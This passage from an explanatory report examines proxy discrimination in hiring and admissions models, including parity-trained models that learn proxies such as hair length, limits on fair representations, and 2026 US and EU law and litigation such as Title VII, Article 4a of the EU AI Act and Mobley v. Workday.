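In one simulation of 2,000 job candidates, past hiring had depended only on work experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women five, and women generally had longer hair. The finished model did not receive sex as an input, so it used hair length to decide whom to favour. It selected women and men at almost equal rates, but it rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the old process would have hired, and it selected some long-haired men with less experience.

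Lipton and colleagues concede that few employers would record hair length, so they repeated the test with data on about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted women and men at nearly the same rate. The researchers simulated prejudice by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as "rejected", then trained a model for parity. Features such as country and field of interest predicted gender only weakly. Five of the 43 applicants who lost their place because of the correction were women.

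*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes how a model could favour applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human–computer interaction, over those in machine learning. A policy meant to help women would then disadvantage a woman who had entered a male-dominated field.

Lipton and colleagues propose using the protected attribute openly and setting a separate cut-off for each group. If an employer has decided how many women and men to accept, taking the highest-scoring people in each group minimizes expected mistakes and preserves the order within groups. In the admissions data, separate cut-offs achieved a women-to-men admission ratio of 78.3%, compared with 77.6% for the parity-trained model at the same accuracy, which was the highest ratio that model could achieve. Separate cut-offs could raise the ratio to almost 100% while reducing accuracy by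 less than one further percentage point.

Separate cut-offs for men and women are easier to explain to a rejected applicant than a penalty for short hair, but they treat people differently because of sex, which may be unlawful. Lipton and colleagues argue that hiding sex from the model doesn't necessarily prevent such treatment. If the other features fully reveal sex, a flexible enough model can reproduce any rule that uses sex directly.

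The problem comes from pursuing equal selection rates, so it doesn't affect every method that uses the attribute in training. Train then mask would give hair length no weight in the simulation, because hair length didn't affect past hiring after accounting for experience. But it would leave most of the difference in hiring rates, since the men had more experience. An employer that pursues parity can at least compare the rankings within each group before and after the correction to find out who lost a place and why.

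### No guarantee for every later use

Lechner and colleagues prove that no useful representation of data can guarantee fairness for every later task, so a company cannot clean its data once and assume that every department's use of them will be fair.

Part of the reason is that the applicant pool can change. Any rule that accepts some people and rejects others will accept someone from one group and reject someone from the other. If all the applicants for the next job resemble those two people, the rule accepts everyone from one group and no one from the other. Such an extreme pool would not occur in practice, but smaller changes can also create a gap in acceptance rates, as when reaction speed became a proxy for race in the pymetrics example.

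Keeping the same population doesn't solve the problem for equalised odds. Suppose that 50% of men and 30% of women are qualified for an engineering job, half of each group is suited to a sales job, and the two abilities are unrelated within each sex. A representation that supports perfect predictions for both jobs also lets someone apply the engineering rule to the sales job. That rule would accept 50% of the men who are suited to sales but only 30% of the women who are. Lechner and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable if the two jobs suit different sets of people and the groups' base rates differ for at least one job.

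This standard is demanding because the representation must protect against every possible user, including one who wants to discriminate. A manager who only wanted good salespeople would have no reason to use the engineering rule. Lechner and colleagues also explain that many earlier papers report success because the designers of the representations knew the population on which they would be judged and, for measures such as equalised odds, the correct labels too. If the population is fixed, a representation that contains no information about group guarantees equal selection rates for every task.

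*Fair Representation* (2021) offers approximate guarantees for several measures of group fairness at once, even when the designer doesn't know what task the representation will be used for. Exact guarantees for all these measures are possible only when the groups' base rates are equal. A vendor could therefore reasonably certify a representation for a stated population and measure, but could not support a claim that its data is "bias-free".

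### Who decides which features are legitimate

The sickle cell test and the career gap both correlate with a protected attribute, but correlation alone doesn't show which one an organisation may use. Some researchers have tried to settle this with statistics. Tschantz describes a definition by Kraemer and colleagues under which a feature is a proxy only if the protected attribute predicts the outcome better than the feature does. This definition correctly excludes the sickle cell test, because the gene variant predicts the disease far better than race does.

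But this definition inherits any bias in the outcome. If managers consistently gave bad ratings to people with career gaps out of prejudice against time off, the gaps could predict the ratings better than sex did, and the definition would not count them as a proxy for sex. Statistics can show what a feature predicts, and sometimes what causes what, but not whether the outcome is worth predicting or whether it is fair to hold the feature against someone.

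Sharma leaves much of the choice to the organisation, which sets the strength of evidence B and can use accepted features such as credit scores as a guide. The organisation knows its business best, but it also profits from keeping predictive features. Sharma acknowledges that the framework reflects a lender's view and that loan applicants have less power over these systems.

Tschantz would leave such questions to "domain experts, democratic processes, or public opinion". These sources could easily disagree. An actuary may see credit scores as a sound measure of risk, while voters see them as a penalty for being poor. Lipton and colleagues want the trade-off to be visible to policymakers, who could debate a cut-off for each group more easily than a parameter setting inside a training algorithm.

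The people being scored could also have a say, as benefit recipients did on Amsterdam's advisory council. One objection raised in that consultation was that fraud was too rare to justify using so much personal data, an issue no proxy test would have identified. The consultation did not produce agreement.

Leaving the decision entirely to the organisation seems the weakest of these options, because the people harmed by a bad choice have no part in making it. At a minimum, an organisation could publish the correlated features it keeps and its reason for keeping each one. Outsiders could then challenge those reasons, which they can't do if the organisation says only that the model passed its proxy test.

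## What the law requires, allows and forbids

Few statutes mention proxy suppression, so its legality depends mostly on general rules about discrimination and personal data. Several of those rules changed in 2026. In the United States, the main dispute is whether an engineer may use people's race or sex to make a model fairer.

### Using group labels in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination at work, forbids employers to treat people worse because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A method's risk of breaking this law depends on when it uses the label for one of these characteristics.

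| When the method uses the label | Examples | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| To measure a finished model | Four-fifths test, proxy tests | Low |
| To train a model or choose between models | Adversarial training, train then mask, pymetrics' search for a model that passes | Disputed |
| To score each applicant | Distribution repair, residuals, separate cut-offs | High |

Methods in the last row can give two people with identical records different scores because one is a woman, which is hard to reconcile with Title VII whatever their purpose.

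The argument about the middle row depends on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court case about New Haven's firefighters. The city threw out the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better and it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In 2009 the Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would lose such a lawsuit.

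Defenders of fairness-aware design read the case narrowly. They argue that the city's mistake was discarding the results after firefighters had spent time and money preparing for the exam. Future applicants, in their view, have no similar claim to being scored by a particular algorithm, so an employer may replace a model that screens out too many Black applicants. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, adds that a limit on how closely a model's output tracks race applies to the system's design and doesn't benefit or burden any individual because of race. He cites the legal scholar Jason Bent, who argues that some race-aware constraints should survive both constitutional and statutory challenges.

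The Justice Department disagrees. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the June opinion against the four-fifths guidelines, concludes that even a neutral action taken to alter racial balance is intentional discrimination against members of the group that loses places. Under this reading, pymetrics' procedure looks vulnerable because it changes a model's features until the groups' pass rates are close enough.

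That conclusion has weaker support than its wording suggests. The opinion relies on a voting-rights decision about government actors and on a dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case. A court might not extend the rule to a private employer's choice of features.

An employer is legally safer if it would have made the change for accuracy alone. If prejudiced managers produced the ratings used to train a model, better ratings help it predict performance more accurately, whoever benefits. Masking gendered words, for example, made the shortlist more accurate in Peña and colleagues' test. An employer that records such a reason when it makes the change has a defence that doesn't depend on how courts read *Ricci*.

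### Sensitive data in the European Union

In the EU, the first obstacle to testing for bias is data protection law, which restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so an engineer testing for sex bias needs to follow only the ordinary rules for personal data.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, use special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set out this permission in a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers, the organisations that use a system, and to AI systems that are not high-risk. According to its preamble, this is because deployers can also cause bias and because bias can arise in lower-risk tools, such as those that score applications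 for public permits.

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, an organisation may use the data only if strictly necessary, and must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
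- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and no others would do.

These conditions suit methods that need people's ethnicity only during training, such as Sharma's feature adjuster. They suit distribution repair badly, because it would need every applicant's ethnicity for as long as the model was in use. The conditions could also make good auditing harder. The pymetrics and Amsterdam results suggest that an organisation should test its model on new applicants, but if it has deleted its ethnicity data, it will have to collect such data again. The fourth condition may also make it difficult to hire an outside auditor.

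The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* (2026). The deadlines for high-risk systems' duties, which include looking for and correcting bias, have moved to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For deployers and for other systems, Article 4a permits bias testing but does not require it.

### Rules that name proxies

No US state appears to require organisations to remove every proxy, but a few rules mention proxies. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use ZIP codes as a proxy for protected classes. The ban applies to use as a proxy, so an employer that used ZIP codes only to estimate commuting time could argue that it complied, although a model might still infer race from the same data.

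California's employment regulations, which have covered automated decisions since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. A selection criterion that uses a proxy is unlawful only if it also discriminates. Under the regulations, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a claim or a defence, which gives employers a reason to test.

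Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 AI act before it took effect, and the new law drops the act's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not mention proxies. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. Developers must tell the organisations that use their tools about known limitations and the kinds of data used to train them. A person who gets an adverse decision must receive a plain description of the tool's role within 30 days. They can also correct wrong facts and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable", but they have no right to correct a score or prediction.

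These rights would do little for someone with a career gap. The record of the gap is accurate, so there is no error to correct, and the notice need not reveal that the gap acted as a proxy for sex. The law also exempts content moderation, so it does not cover the toxicity classifiers described earlier. The law applies from January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

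### When a proxy counts as direct discrimination in Europe

European and UK law can treat a sufficiently close proxy as the protected characteristic itself, so using one can count as direct discrimination. An organisation can defend indirect discrimination by showing that its rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, but direct discrimination usually has no such defence.

Weerts and colleagues argue that a model discriminates directly if it uses a proxy that is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. Requiring an inextricable link sets a strict test of the proxy's capacity to stand in for the characteristic. Their framework builds on cases about human decisions. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61,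 did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, even though the council did not intend to disadvantage men. Lack of intent would also be no defence if an algorithm made the decision.

The law can treat a feature as a protected characteristic even if the feature predicts the characteristic but not the reverse. In *Dekker*, also decided in 1990, the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. Pregnancy would score low on Datta and colleagues' measure of association, which requires the feature and the attribute to predict each other, because most women are not pregnant at any given time. An auditor who relied on that measure could clear a feature that a European court would treat as sex. Sharma's test would flag pregnancy because it measures only what share of the people with a given value belong to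 the group.

The career gap is not linked closely enough to sex for a claim of direct discrimination, because a fifth of the people with one are men. An employer that rejected everyone with a gap would face a claim of indirect discrimination and could try to justify the rule. Attendance at the former boys' school, combined with age, identifies some people as men with certainty. Using a model that marked down exactly those people would support a strong claim of direct discrimination, even though neither feature alone would. It is less clear how a court would treat a model that infers sex correctly 98% of the time, because the cases concern rules with an exact link to sex, and learning algorithms usually infer it accurately but not perfectly.

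### Who is liable

When an employer buys its screening tool from a vendor, a rejected applicant may have a claim against the employer, the vendor or both. The leading case against a vendor is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and every application failed, as Swisher recounts.

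Federal discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday was not the employer for these jobs. The court still let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be the employers' "agent". Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their usual job of rejecting or advancing candidates. The court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but not those of disparate impact. In 2025 it also preliminarily approved a nationwide collective action over age discrimination, HR Dive reported.

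On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled on which of the plaintiffs' newer claims could go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, set out the results:

- **California law.** These claims survived, even for applicants elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. As an agent, it would be liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable.
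- **Disability.** One plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, may argue that the tools inferred her health from proxies such as medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery.
- **Race.** The judge dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's new claim because she had not asked permission to add it.
- **Workday as employer.** The judge struck out a new theory based on how Workday hires its own staff, also because the plaintiffs lacked permission to add it.

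The disability claim is the most relevant to proxy detection. A career gap can result from illness as well as childcare, so an employer that has tested the gap only as a proxy for sex would also need to test it as a proxy for disability. But the ruling decides only what the plaintiffs may try to prove, not whether Workday's tools used medical leave. In July, the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

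*Harper v. Sirius XM Radio*, filed in Michigan in August 2025, targets an employer instead. According to Swisher, the complaint alleges that Sirius XM used screening tools from the vendor iCIMS that relied on race-correlated data, including ZIP codes, schools and employment history, and disproportionately excluded African American applicants. Showing that ZIP codes correlate with race establishes only that they could serve as a proxy for it. The plaintiff will also need evidence of what the tool did with them, most of which belongs to the companies.

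Such evidence may be hard to get. In May 2026, a magistrate judge in the Workday case refused to make the company hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated them. Swisher says the plaintiffs might still be able to get the underlying data, but warns that the ruling encourages companies to run their bias tests through lawyers. Law firms already recommend this. A company could then learn, without applicants or regulators finding out, that its model relies on a proxy.

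Colorado's new law divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to each one's part in the violation. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended or marketed. Contracts that make one company pay for the other's discrimination are generally void, so a vendor can't use one to shift all liability for a biased tool to its customers.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

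In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to rely on disparate impact as little as possible. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then dropped the theory. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 9, 2026 goes further by reinterpreting Title VII itself. The office argues that disparate impact should serve only to expose practices that are probably intentional discrimination, and that a claim should face three limits.

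The career-gap rule passes 60% of women and 90% of men. Under the guidelines, an employer with that disparity would need a study showing that gaps predict performance. Under the opinion, selection procedures would be presumed job-related, and only a rule with "no plausible job-relatedness" could create liability. An employer could probably avoid liability by saying that skills fade during a long absence.

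The applicants would also have to prove that the gap rule caused the disparity. This is easy with one rule but much harder with a model that combines hundreds of features. Finally, they would have to identify an alternative that has less impact and works equally well, with no extra cost or burden. Train then mask reduced accuracy only slightly on the Adult data, but an employer could argue that even this small loss made it a worse method.

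The opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) argues that it contradicts both the statute and decades of court decisions. Former EEOC leaders called it "legally flawed", according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. The opinion also does not address age discrimination, the subject of the collective action against Workday. Plaintiffs can also sue under state law, and Judge Lin let the California claims proceed 13 days after the opinion.

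Employers now face conflicting incentives. An employer that finds a racial disparity and adjusts its model risks a complaint from the applicants who lose places, with the federal government on their side, but leaving the model alone risks a lawsuit from the applicants it screens out. Not testing the model leaves fewer records but doesn't remove the disparity, and in California it weakens the employer's defence.

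The overall effect is probably a weaker incentive to suppress proxies, particularly by methods that aim at equal selection rates. Some incentive remains even on the Justice Department's view, because choosing a feature as a stand-in for race is still intentional discrimination, and under the opinion statistics can be one kind of evidence for it.

### Swisher's mutual-information ceiling

Swisher proposes replacing the argument about individual features with a single number, the mutual information between a model's decision and a protected characteristic:

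I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

where X is the characteristic, Y is the decision, and the sum covers every combination of the two. In his example, a model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. The result is 0.278 bits, on a scale where 0 means that the decision reveals nothing about race and 1 means that it reveals race completely. If a legislature set the ceiling at 0.1 bits, the model would presumptively discriminate by proxy. The organisation could rebut this by showing a compelling interest and the lack of a less discriminatory design.

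The test helps applicants because they do not have to work out which of a model's features caused the disparity. It also detects complex proxies if they affect the decision. But a ceiling of 0.1 bits would be much more lenient than it looks. The table compares this ceiling with the four-fifths rule for two groups of equal size.

| Selection rates | Ratio | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% (Swisher's example) | 0.25 | 0.278 bits |
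| 90% and 60% (career-gap rule) | 0.67 | 0.091 bits |
| 10% and 2% (a selective job) | 0.20 | 0.022 bits |

All three fail the four-fifths rule, but only the first exceeds the ceiling. In the selective job, one group is five times as likely to succeed, but the score is low because nearly everyone in both groups is rejected. Mutual information misses rare proxies in a data column for the same reason.

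Small groups cause a similar problem. If a group is 5% of applicants, and a model rejects all of them while accepting half of everyone else, the score is only 0.048 bits. Swisher suggests dividing by the uncertainty about the characteristic, which raises the score to 17%, above a 10% ceiling. This correction seems essential, but it doesn't help with the selective job, where the score stays at about 2%. A legislature would have to set a lower ceiling for selective decisions or keep the four-fifths rule alongside the new one.

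The test measures effect, so it can't show that a model relied on a proxy, even though it is called a test for proxy discrimination. Swisher also writes that the test needs no additional data, because the data used to train and validate the model are ordinarily enough. That is true only if those data record race, which they often don't.

His proposal for classification impact assessments may be more useful. Before using a model for important decisions, an organisation would give a government agency its training data, features and test results, and the public could comment. Because the law would require these disclosures, a company could not keep its measurements secret by having lawyers run the tests.

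### The weakest total proxy power

Frank Fagan proposes a comparative test in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025). As Swisher summarises it, a decision tool is "narrowly tailored", the constitutional standard for using race, if it has the weakest total proxy power of the available alternatives, as measured by regression. Fagan also wants lawmakers to cap the proxy power of any tool.

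The comparison avoids setting an arbitrary threshold, and it would reward an employer for looking for a better model, as some lenders already do. Without the cap, however, a bad tool would pass if the alternatives were worse. An ordinary regression can also miss complex proxies, such as the two columns in the coin-toss example.

The result also depends on what counts as an available alternative. A lottery has no proxy power, so it would be a better alternative to every hiring model unless the law also required a minimum level of performance. Setting that minimum means deciding how much accuracy an employer must give up to weaken a proxy. In the Office of Legal Counsel's view, an employer would not have to give up any.
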